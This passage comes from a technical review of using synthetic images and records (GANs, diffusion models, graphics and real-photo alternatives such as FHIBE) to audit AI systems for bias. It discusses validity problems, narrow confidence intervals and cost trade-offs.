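The set that Colbois and colleagues recommended was almost useless for ranking these models, and ControlFace10k, also designed for testing, tended to rank them in reverse order. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that the 2021 evaluation covered only 64 identities. Its conclusion may have held for the systems and the real dataset it used, but did not extend to newer models and other real data.

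MorphFace and Vec2Face agreed with the real test sets about as well as the real sets agreed with one another. Even these two were much better at ranking error rates than at measuring them. When the threshold allowed one false match in 1,000, the share of genuine matches that a model rejected differed from the figure on real data by an average of 11 or 12 percentage points.

Statistical similarity to real photographs, a common check on realism, did not identify the best synthetic sets. The images in CemiFace were closer to real photographs than those in MorphFace or Vec2Face, but its agreement with real sets on rankings was only 0.65. Borsukiewicz and colleagues recommend comparing results directly and accepting a synthetic set only if its results differ from those of real sets no more than the real sets' results differ from each other. They did not break their results down by race, sex or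 age, so a set that gives the correct ranking of recognition systems might still give the wrong ranking of groups of people.

*Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* gives an example of disagreement about bias itself. The effect of a facial attribute on a fake-face detector's bias differed between synthetic images and real photographs. This is less surprising than it would be for a gender classifier, because a detector's task is to treat the two kinds of image differently. A detector might catch fake faces with and without glasses equally well, but wrongly flag more real photographs of people with glasses. An audit that used only synthetic faces would miss those false accusations. (In the dispute over skin colour in gender classifiers, by contrast, the synthetic faces and the real portraits measured different quantities.)

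### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

When an auditor treats synthetic records as newly observed people, the standard margin-of-error formula leaves out the uncertainty in the generator's estimate of the population.

Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, measured the damage. They treated the 45,222 people in the Adult dataset as a whole population, so that they knew the true answers, and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. From each sample they generated 5,000 synthetic people, either with CTGAN or with Synthpop, a statistical program that fits one column after another. They then calculated 95% confidence intervals from the synthetic data. About 95% of these should have contained the true value:

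| Data | True average age inside the interval | After correction | True effect of age on income inside the interval | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real samples | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

CTGAN's estimates of mean age were only 1.6% too low on average. But they varied from one sample to the next about 16 times as much as the standard formula implied, so most confidence intervals did not contain the true mean.

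The correction in the table multiplies the standard error, the formula's estimate of the typical random error, by $\sqrt{1+m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of synthetic records and $n$ the number of real ones. For an average, the usual standard error is $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the spread of individual values. The corrected one is therefore

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{1+\frac{m}{n}} = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}}$$

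As $m$ grows, this approaches $s/\sqrt{n}$, the standard error from the real data alone. Suppose a generator has learned about a group from only 20 people, and the tested model is correct for 80% of them. With 10,000 synthetic people, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points, but the corrected margin is about 18 points.

Even this correction is a minimum, because it assumes that the generator's errors shrink as fast as ordinary sampling error when the real dataset grows, and CTGAN's did not. In a simulation with invented patients, the usual formula understated the error in average age by 46% when CTGAN was trained on 50 patients and by 79% when it was trained on 5,000. Decruyenaere and colleagues recommended simpler statistical generators for people who need valid statistical conclusions. They did not test diffusion models, but expected them to have the same problem.

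An auditor who treated CTGAN's records as real people could easily report a statistically significant gap between two groups that a fair model treats alike. 3S Testing avoids part of the problem by measuring how much results vary between several generators. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* also describes later work by Decruyenaere's team on removing bias from estimates based on synthetic data, which brought the share of confidence intervals containing the true value close to the stated level. It recommends checking, separately for each subgroup, how realistic a generator's records are and how much of the subgroup's variety they cover.

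### The need for real data from the new domain

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines three uses of synthetic data: replacing private records, enlarging training sets and making statistical estimates more precise. It does not cover testing models on simulated data, but one of its arguments applies there too. People turn to synthetic data because they lack real data from the population they care about. Without those real data, they cannot check whether the synthetic data have worked, so their results stay in what the researchers call "epistemic limbo".

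A hospital might use synthetic patients to estimate how a model would treat older women at a second hospital. Even if the synthetic results matched the results for its own older women perfectly, this would not show whether the second hospital's patients differ, which was the original question.

Kulynych and colleagues think the circle is often possible to break, because checking a result takes much less data than training a model. A few hundred real cases may be enough where training would need thousands. They also recommend statistical methods that combine a small number of reliable measurements with many cheap, imperfect ones. One of these, prediction-powered inference, can estimate an error rate from $n$ labelled records and $N$ unlabelled ones from the same population:

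$$\hat{E} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{e}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i - \tilde{e}_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the tested model is wrong according to the true label, and $\tilde{e}_i$ is 1 if it is wrong according to a label guessed by another model. The first term is the apparent error rate on the unlabelled records, and the second term corrects that rate.

Suppose the second hospital has 10,000 unlabelled X-rays of older women, and doctors label another 200 chosen at random. The tested model disagrees with the guessed labels on 12% of the 10,000 and 11% of the 200, and with the doctors' labels on 8% of the 200. The estimated error rate is $12 + (8 - 11) = 9\%$. The confidence interval is valid even if the guessed labels are poor, although it will then be wider.

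In this example the X-rays are real and only the labels are synthetic. Kulynych and colleagues note that most such methods work only for partly synthetic data like this and that research on guarantees for fully synthetic records has only recently begun.

### What an auditor may report

A synthetic result needs the least support when an auditor presents it as a lead to check. If a model fails on synthetic images of women with short hair, and human raters agree about what the images show, the auditor has good reason to test the model on real women with short hair. A mistaken lead wastes some time and money. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because the generator may not have produced images of the kinds of people on whom the model fails.

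An auditor who reports a ranking of subgroups needs evidence that the generator ranks groups correctly for the kind of data and model being audited. The chest CT study provides some of this evidence for one generator and one collection of scans, while the results for SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k show how badly an unchecked test set can rank models. If the evidence supports a ranking, an auditor with a limited budget could use it to decide which groups to recruit first for a test on real people.

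The size of an effect is the hardest thing to report. An auditor can always state it for the test images, for example by giving the share of a classifier's decisions that changed when lipstick was added to a set of synthetic faces. But to say that a model makes 12 percentage points more errors on one group of real people than on another, the auditor needs real, labelled cases from that population. If the true error rates are 20% and 8%, an auditor who randomly samples 150 people from each group can measure the gap to within about 8 points, which is enough to confirm that it exists but not to establish its exact size.

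## Diffusion models, computer graphics and new photographs as alternatives

Many researchers now prefer other tools to GANs for making test images. Jung and colleagues used a diffusion model to make their paired images of men and women because they thought earlier GAN-based methods often produced poor images or changed attributes that should have stayed the same. They also objected to test sets made entirely of synthetic faces, like that of Liang and colleagues, because such faces may differ from real photographs. A GAN can also make only the kind of picture it was trained on, so one trained on portraits cannot show the same person at work in a hospital.

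### Editing a photograph with words

A text-to-image diffusion model makes an image by removing noise, guided by a caption. To edit a real photograph, a program first runs the denoising steps in reverse to find noise from which the model would recreate the photograph. It then removes that noise using a different caption.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the whole test. One model captions each photograph. A language model then changes one element of the caption, such as the subject, an adjective or the background, so the auditor does not have to list the attributes to test. Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption. Changing a single word can otherwise produce a completely different picture, so the program reuses the original's "attention maps", which link each word to a region of the image.

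Prabhu and colleagues tried this on four image classifiers, using photographs of 15 kinds of object from ImageNet, a standard collection. Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points on the edited images. As a control, the program also reconstructed the photographs without editing them, which changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. One classifier, for example, recognised a dog sled when huskies pulled it but not when schnauzers did.

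Wrong labels could account for much of the drop. Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited images and thought the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a classifier with 80% accuracy could lose 4 points for that reason alone. The control would not reveal these errors, because a reconstructed photograph still shows the same object.

The edits also introduced stereotypes. When the program changed the word "woman" to "lifeguard", Stable Diffusion made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered the people's apparent race. Prabhu and colleagues removed eight such images from a set of 781. The problem would be more serious in a fairness audit, where a test of how a classifier handles athletes could end up measuring how it handles race instead.

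### Plates without food

A text-to-image model can also introduce a confounder even when it generates an image from scratch, because it may depict an object differently from the source dataset. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". This was mainly because plates in ImageNet usually have food on them and Stable Diffusion's were almost always empty, not because of the grass.

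Vendrow and colleagues avoided this with Textual Inversion, a method that learns a new "word" from example images. They learned one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and used it in place of the ordinary name. With the new word for "plate", accuracy was 90% on ordinary plates, 75% on plates in the grass and 6% on empty plates. They then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and confirmed that emptiness caused the failure.

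An auditor who prompts Stable Diffusion for "a photo of an elderly Black woman" could make the same mistake if the images it typically produces differ in lighting or clothing from those in the source dataset. The remedy needs example images, so it is harder to use for a group that is missing from the source dataset.

Diffusion models also fail more often on unusual requests. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to discard images that lacked the object or the requested setting. About 93% of the ordinary images passed, compared with 80% of those set in grass and 63% set on a beach. For some of the harder settings, this filtering could leave a class with no images.

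### Masks for medical images

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and used it to test medical models. Their main problem was entanglement. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so the two usually appear together, and a text edit that removed the collapsed lung could also remove the drain.

Their solution uses two masks, which mark the area to change and the area to protect. After each denoising step, the program restores the protected area:

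$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow m_{\text{keep}}\,\hat{x}_{t-1} + (1-m_{\text{keep}})\,x_{t-1}$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ is the partly denoised edited image, $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ is the original with the same amount of noise, and $m_{\text{keep}}$ is 1 inside the protected area and 0 outside it. The rest of the picture can adjust slightly, which avoids visible seams.

In one test, the researchers removed the signs of COVID-19 from X-rays of infected patients. In another, they removed collapsed lungs but kept the drains. They ran both sets through detectors trained on skewed data and through detectors trained on better data:

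| Detector (2023) | Accuracy, real X-rays | Accuracy, edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, skewed training data | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, better training data | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, skewed training data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, better training data | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The first detector was trained on infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. It identified the collection from clues such as printed markers, and still classified most X-rays as COVID-19 after the signs of disease were gone. The better detectors act as a control, because editing artefacts would probably have caused errors in them too. The control is imperfect because the edited sets contain only patients without the disease, while the real sets contain patients with and without it.

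The drain test shows how editing can supply images of a rare combination. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no collapsed lung, and RadEdit produced 628. However, someone had to suspect the drains first, and experts had to outline every drain and collapsed lung. Pérez-García and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. They acknowledged that masks cannot rule out unwanted changes, and that their method could not yet enlarge a heart, because the outlines of the organs would have to move.

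The masks made a measurable difference. When the researchers used them to add fluid to X-rays of healthy lungs, a program that outlines lungs scored 93.9 out of 100 for overlap with the true outline, close to its 95.5 on unedited X-rays. It scored 78.9 with LANCE's editing method, which uses no masks, mainly because the edits moved the edges of the lungs.

### One photograph, ten faces

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the faces in 48 photographs of people in six occupations, keeping the clothes, pose and background. They made ten versions of each photograph, a man and a woman for each of five racial groups, using a commercial image editor from Google, not a GAN. In a quality check, 97.9% of the 480 images showed the intended race and gender.

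The researchers then tested five AI models that answer questions about pictures. In one task, they gave a model two versions of the same photograph and asked who earned more, who was better educated or whom a user would feel more comfortable approaching. They used 2,160 pairs for each question and showed each pair in both orders. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

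The models tended to pick men as higher earners and women as more approachable. On income, they often ranked Black women below every other group. When asked about income, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always chose the same group in 79% of the 45 pairings of groups, but when asked whom a user would feel comfortable approaching, it did so in only 3%. An audit using only one of these questions would have given a misleading picture of the model.

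Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's multiple-choice answers on their edited images with its answers on ordinary photographs. They measured how far the answers for each group differed from those for everyone, with 0 meaning no difference. For Black people's salaries, the score was 19.4 on ordinary photographs and 3.9 on the edited images. For their education, it was 2.5 on ordinary photographs and 4.9 on the edited images. Backgrounds and clothing may therefore have exaggerated the salary disparity and hidden some of the education disparity, although the two sets also showed different people.

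The editor sometimes changed a person's apparent age or expression. Google made both the editor and one of the tested models, so the two could reflect the same assumptions about how each group looks. The multiple-choice results were similar with other editors, which makes this overlap less likely to explain the findings. Because all the results are based on 48 photographs, Chen and colleagues do not present them as estimates for the general population.

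Text-guided editing allows a wider range of changes than GANs do and can start from real photographs of almost any scene. Entanglement remains a problem, as the examples of the drains and lifeguards show. The auditor must also rely on a model trained on a vast collection of web images, whose skews are harder to examine than those of FFHQ, the dataset used to train StyleGAN2.

### Faces made with computer graphics

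Graphics software offers the most exact control. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) placed a computer-generated person in a virtual room and varied six settings: skin type, wrinkles, two angles of the head, how far the mouth was open, and how far the eyes were closed. It used the pictures to test face detectors from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++. Because every setting was known exactly, nobody had to judge the skin type, and darkening the skin could not also add unrelated features such as earrings.

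All four detectors missed more faces with darker skin and, to a lesser extent, more faces with wrinkles. IBM's results were the least skewed, and the researchers thought this was probably because IBM had improved its product after *Gender Shades*. Bayesian optimisation found 724 failures in 800 pictures, compared with 503 for random sampling.

The search may have created some of the skew. With 1,000 pictures, the difference in skin type was apparent in the search's results but not in the random sample. If the search first finds a few failures on dark-skinned heads turned away from the camera, it will generate many similar pictures, and the missed faces will be darker on average even if only the angle matters. The head could turn as far as 145 degrees, where mostly the back of it is visible. A grid that combined every skin type with every pose would avoid this problem.

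The other weakness is that all the pictures showed one character with different skin, so they could not reveal whether a detector fails on particular facial shapes or hairstyles. Adding another person requires an artist or a 3D scan. Vendrow and colleagues point out that rendered scenes often do not look like photographs, though this matters less for face detectors, some of which accept faces only 36 pixels wide.

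### Photographs taken with consent

Sony's research division instead paid people for new photographs. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, FHIBE, which has 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. The participants agreed to let their pictures be used for testing AI and may withdraw at any time. They reported their own pronouns, ancestry, hairstyle and other details, and annotators outlined faces, bodies and clothing.

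These labels help auditors look for confounders in real photographs. Three face recognition models were less accurate for people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variety in their hairstyles. CLIP often misidentified the gender of people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. This evidence from real photographs supports Balakrishnan and colleagues' view, based on synthetic faces, that hair affects such models' results.

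The labels also helped to explain why two datasets gave opposite results. Detectors found people with darker skin more reliably on FHIBE, but people with lighter skin more reliably on FACET, an older dataset. For one detector, the difference on FHIBE was no longer statistically significant among people whose bodies were mostly visible. The differences on both datasets may therefore reflect how people were standing or what was in front of them more than their skin tone.

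FHIBE was expensive to make. Sony's team collected 28,703 images for about $308,500 and rejected nearly two thirds of them, mostly because of problems with quality or consent, or signs of fraud. Checking, legal work and software cost about $450,000 more. The total was about $74 for each published image, not counting the pay of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it.

Even so, the dataset has few images of some combinations of traits. Dividing the images by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin type gives 1,234 subgroups with a median of nine images, or one or two people at about six images per person. Some subgroups have a single image. Collecting one usable picture from each of 100 people in every subgroup would cost about $3.7 million at the same rates, excluding fixed costs, and probably more because companies pay extra for people who are hard to find. Only 4.4% of the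 images come from Europe, and none show children.

Fraud also affected who was included. Xiang and colleagues removed images that people appeared to have taken from the internet, and these more often showed older and lighter-skinned people. They estimate that about 3.5% of the participants remaining at that stage were still suspicious. Subjects tend to stand close to the camera in the middle of the picture, which probably makes the test easier than one using photographs from the web.

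### Testing face recognition with pictures from the web

Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, found a cheaper way to use real photographs. Their program searches the web for recent pictures of named people and works out which pictures show the right person. Recent pictures are less likely to have been in a company's training data. The program does not store the pictures it finds.

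The program obtains the labels from the face recognition services under test. Each service scores how likely each pair of faces is to show the same person, and the program arranges the scores in a square table. Suppose a search finds seven pictures of an athlete and one each of three strangers. Ideally the table has a block of ones for the seven pictures, which gives it an eigenvalue of 7, while each stranger adds an eigenvalue of 1. The program accepts a name only if exactly one eigenvalue is above 4. The matching eigenvector identifies the athlete's pictures, and a majority vote across the services decides each label.

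Knott and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram between 2022 and 2024, using about 2,200 pictures of celebrities and 58,600 of Olympic athletes. The automatic labels agreed with human ones for about 99.5% of the celebrity pictures and 97.8% of the athlete pictures. Labelling by hand had taken 200 hours. The automatic test takes between a day and four weeks, depending on the number of pictures.

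Amazon's and Verigram's services had markedly higher error rates for Asian women than for other groups when tested on pictures of celebrities. The pattern was different for athletes, so Knott and colleagues suspected that much of the apparent bias came from the pictures. They recommend using real photographs and synthetic experiments together. One of them, Pietro Perona, also worked on both studies of matched faces.

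The method can miss the failures an auditor is looking for. If one service often fails to match pictures of people from a certain group, the program may not find a clear block and will drop those names. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions make the services look slightly more accurate than they are. The celebrity test also had only ten names in each group, and the method cannot include people without many pictures online.

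### How the tools compare

| Tool | Control | Realism | Reach beyond the source dataset | Cost | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Gradual changes to labelled attributes | High for faces | New combinations of learned features | Low per image; human checks cost more | Entanglement, dropped groups |
| Diffusion model | Almost anything in words; masks add precision | High, especially when editing real photographs | Anything similar to its large training set | More computing; many rejected images | Entanglement, web stereotypes |
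| Computer graphics | Exact | Often limited | Anything an artist can build | High for each new person | Few faces and hairstyles |
| FHIBE | None, but detailed labels | Real | Real people from 81 countries and areas | About $74 per image | Tiny subgroups |
| Rapid Test | None | Real | People with many pictures online | A day to four weeks | Drops difficult cases |

No method is best on every criterion. Only the two that use real photographs directly measure errors on real people, but neither can change one feature of a person and keep the rest the same. Diffusion models can produce the widest range of images of the synthetic methods, so they are usually the better choice for an auditor who wants to test an unusual combination of features.

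### What GANs still offer

A GAN's compact latent space lets an auditor move thousands of faces the same distance in one direction and plot how the tested model responds. Equal steps are harder to define with words such as "slightly darker skin". The searches by Li and Xu and the grids by Balakrishnan and colleagues are also practical because the space is compact.

GANs are fast because they produce an image in one pass through the network, while a diffusion model usually needs many. Le Coz and colleagues generated 51,600 images with a diffusion model, and each took about 14 seconds. Faster diffusion models have reduced this advantage, and speed matters less when people have to check every image.

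For tabular data, GANs are still a common choice, mainly through CTGAN. Despite its poor results in the studies by Ramineni and colleagues and by Alattal and colleagues, CTGAN remains in use partly because researchers compare new methods against it as a standard.

Most of the image audits from 2025 and 2026 described here used diffusion models or commercial editors, as in the chest CT study and the audits by Geradts, by Jung and colleagues, and by Chen and colleagues. GANs now appear mostly alongside diffusion models. *GANDiff-FR* combines the two and reports a correlation above 0.85 between results on its synthetic images and results on real datasets. In Borsukiewicz and colleagues' comparison of face recognition test sets, a GAN tied with a diffusion model for first place.

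*Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* gives a good reason to use both GANs and diffusion models. StyleGAN images revealed a significant bias on 17 of 25 attributes for one fake-face detector and on 14 for another, while Stable Diffusion images revealed none for either. For a third detector, Stable Diffusion images revealed more biases than StyleGAN images, on 13 attributes compared with 5. An auditor using only one generator could therefore have reached a different conclusion about which detectors were biased, depending on the generator chosen.
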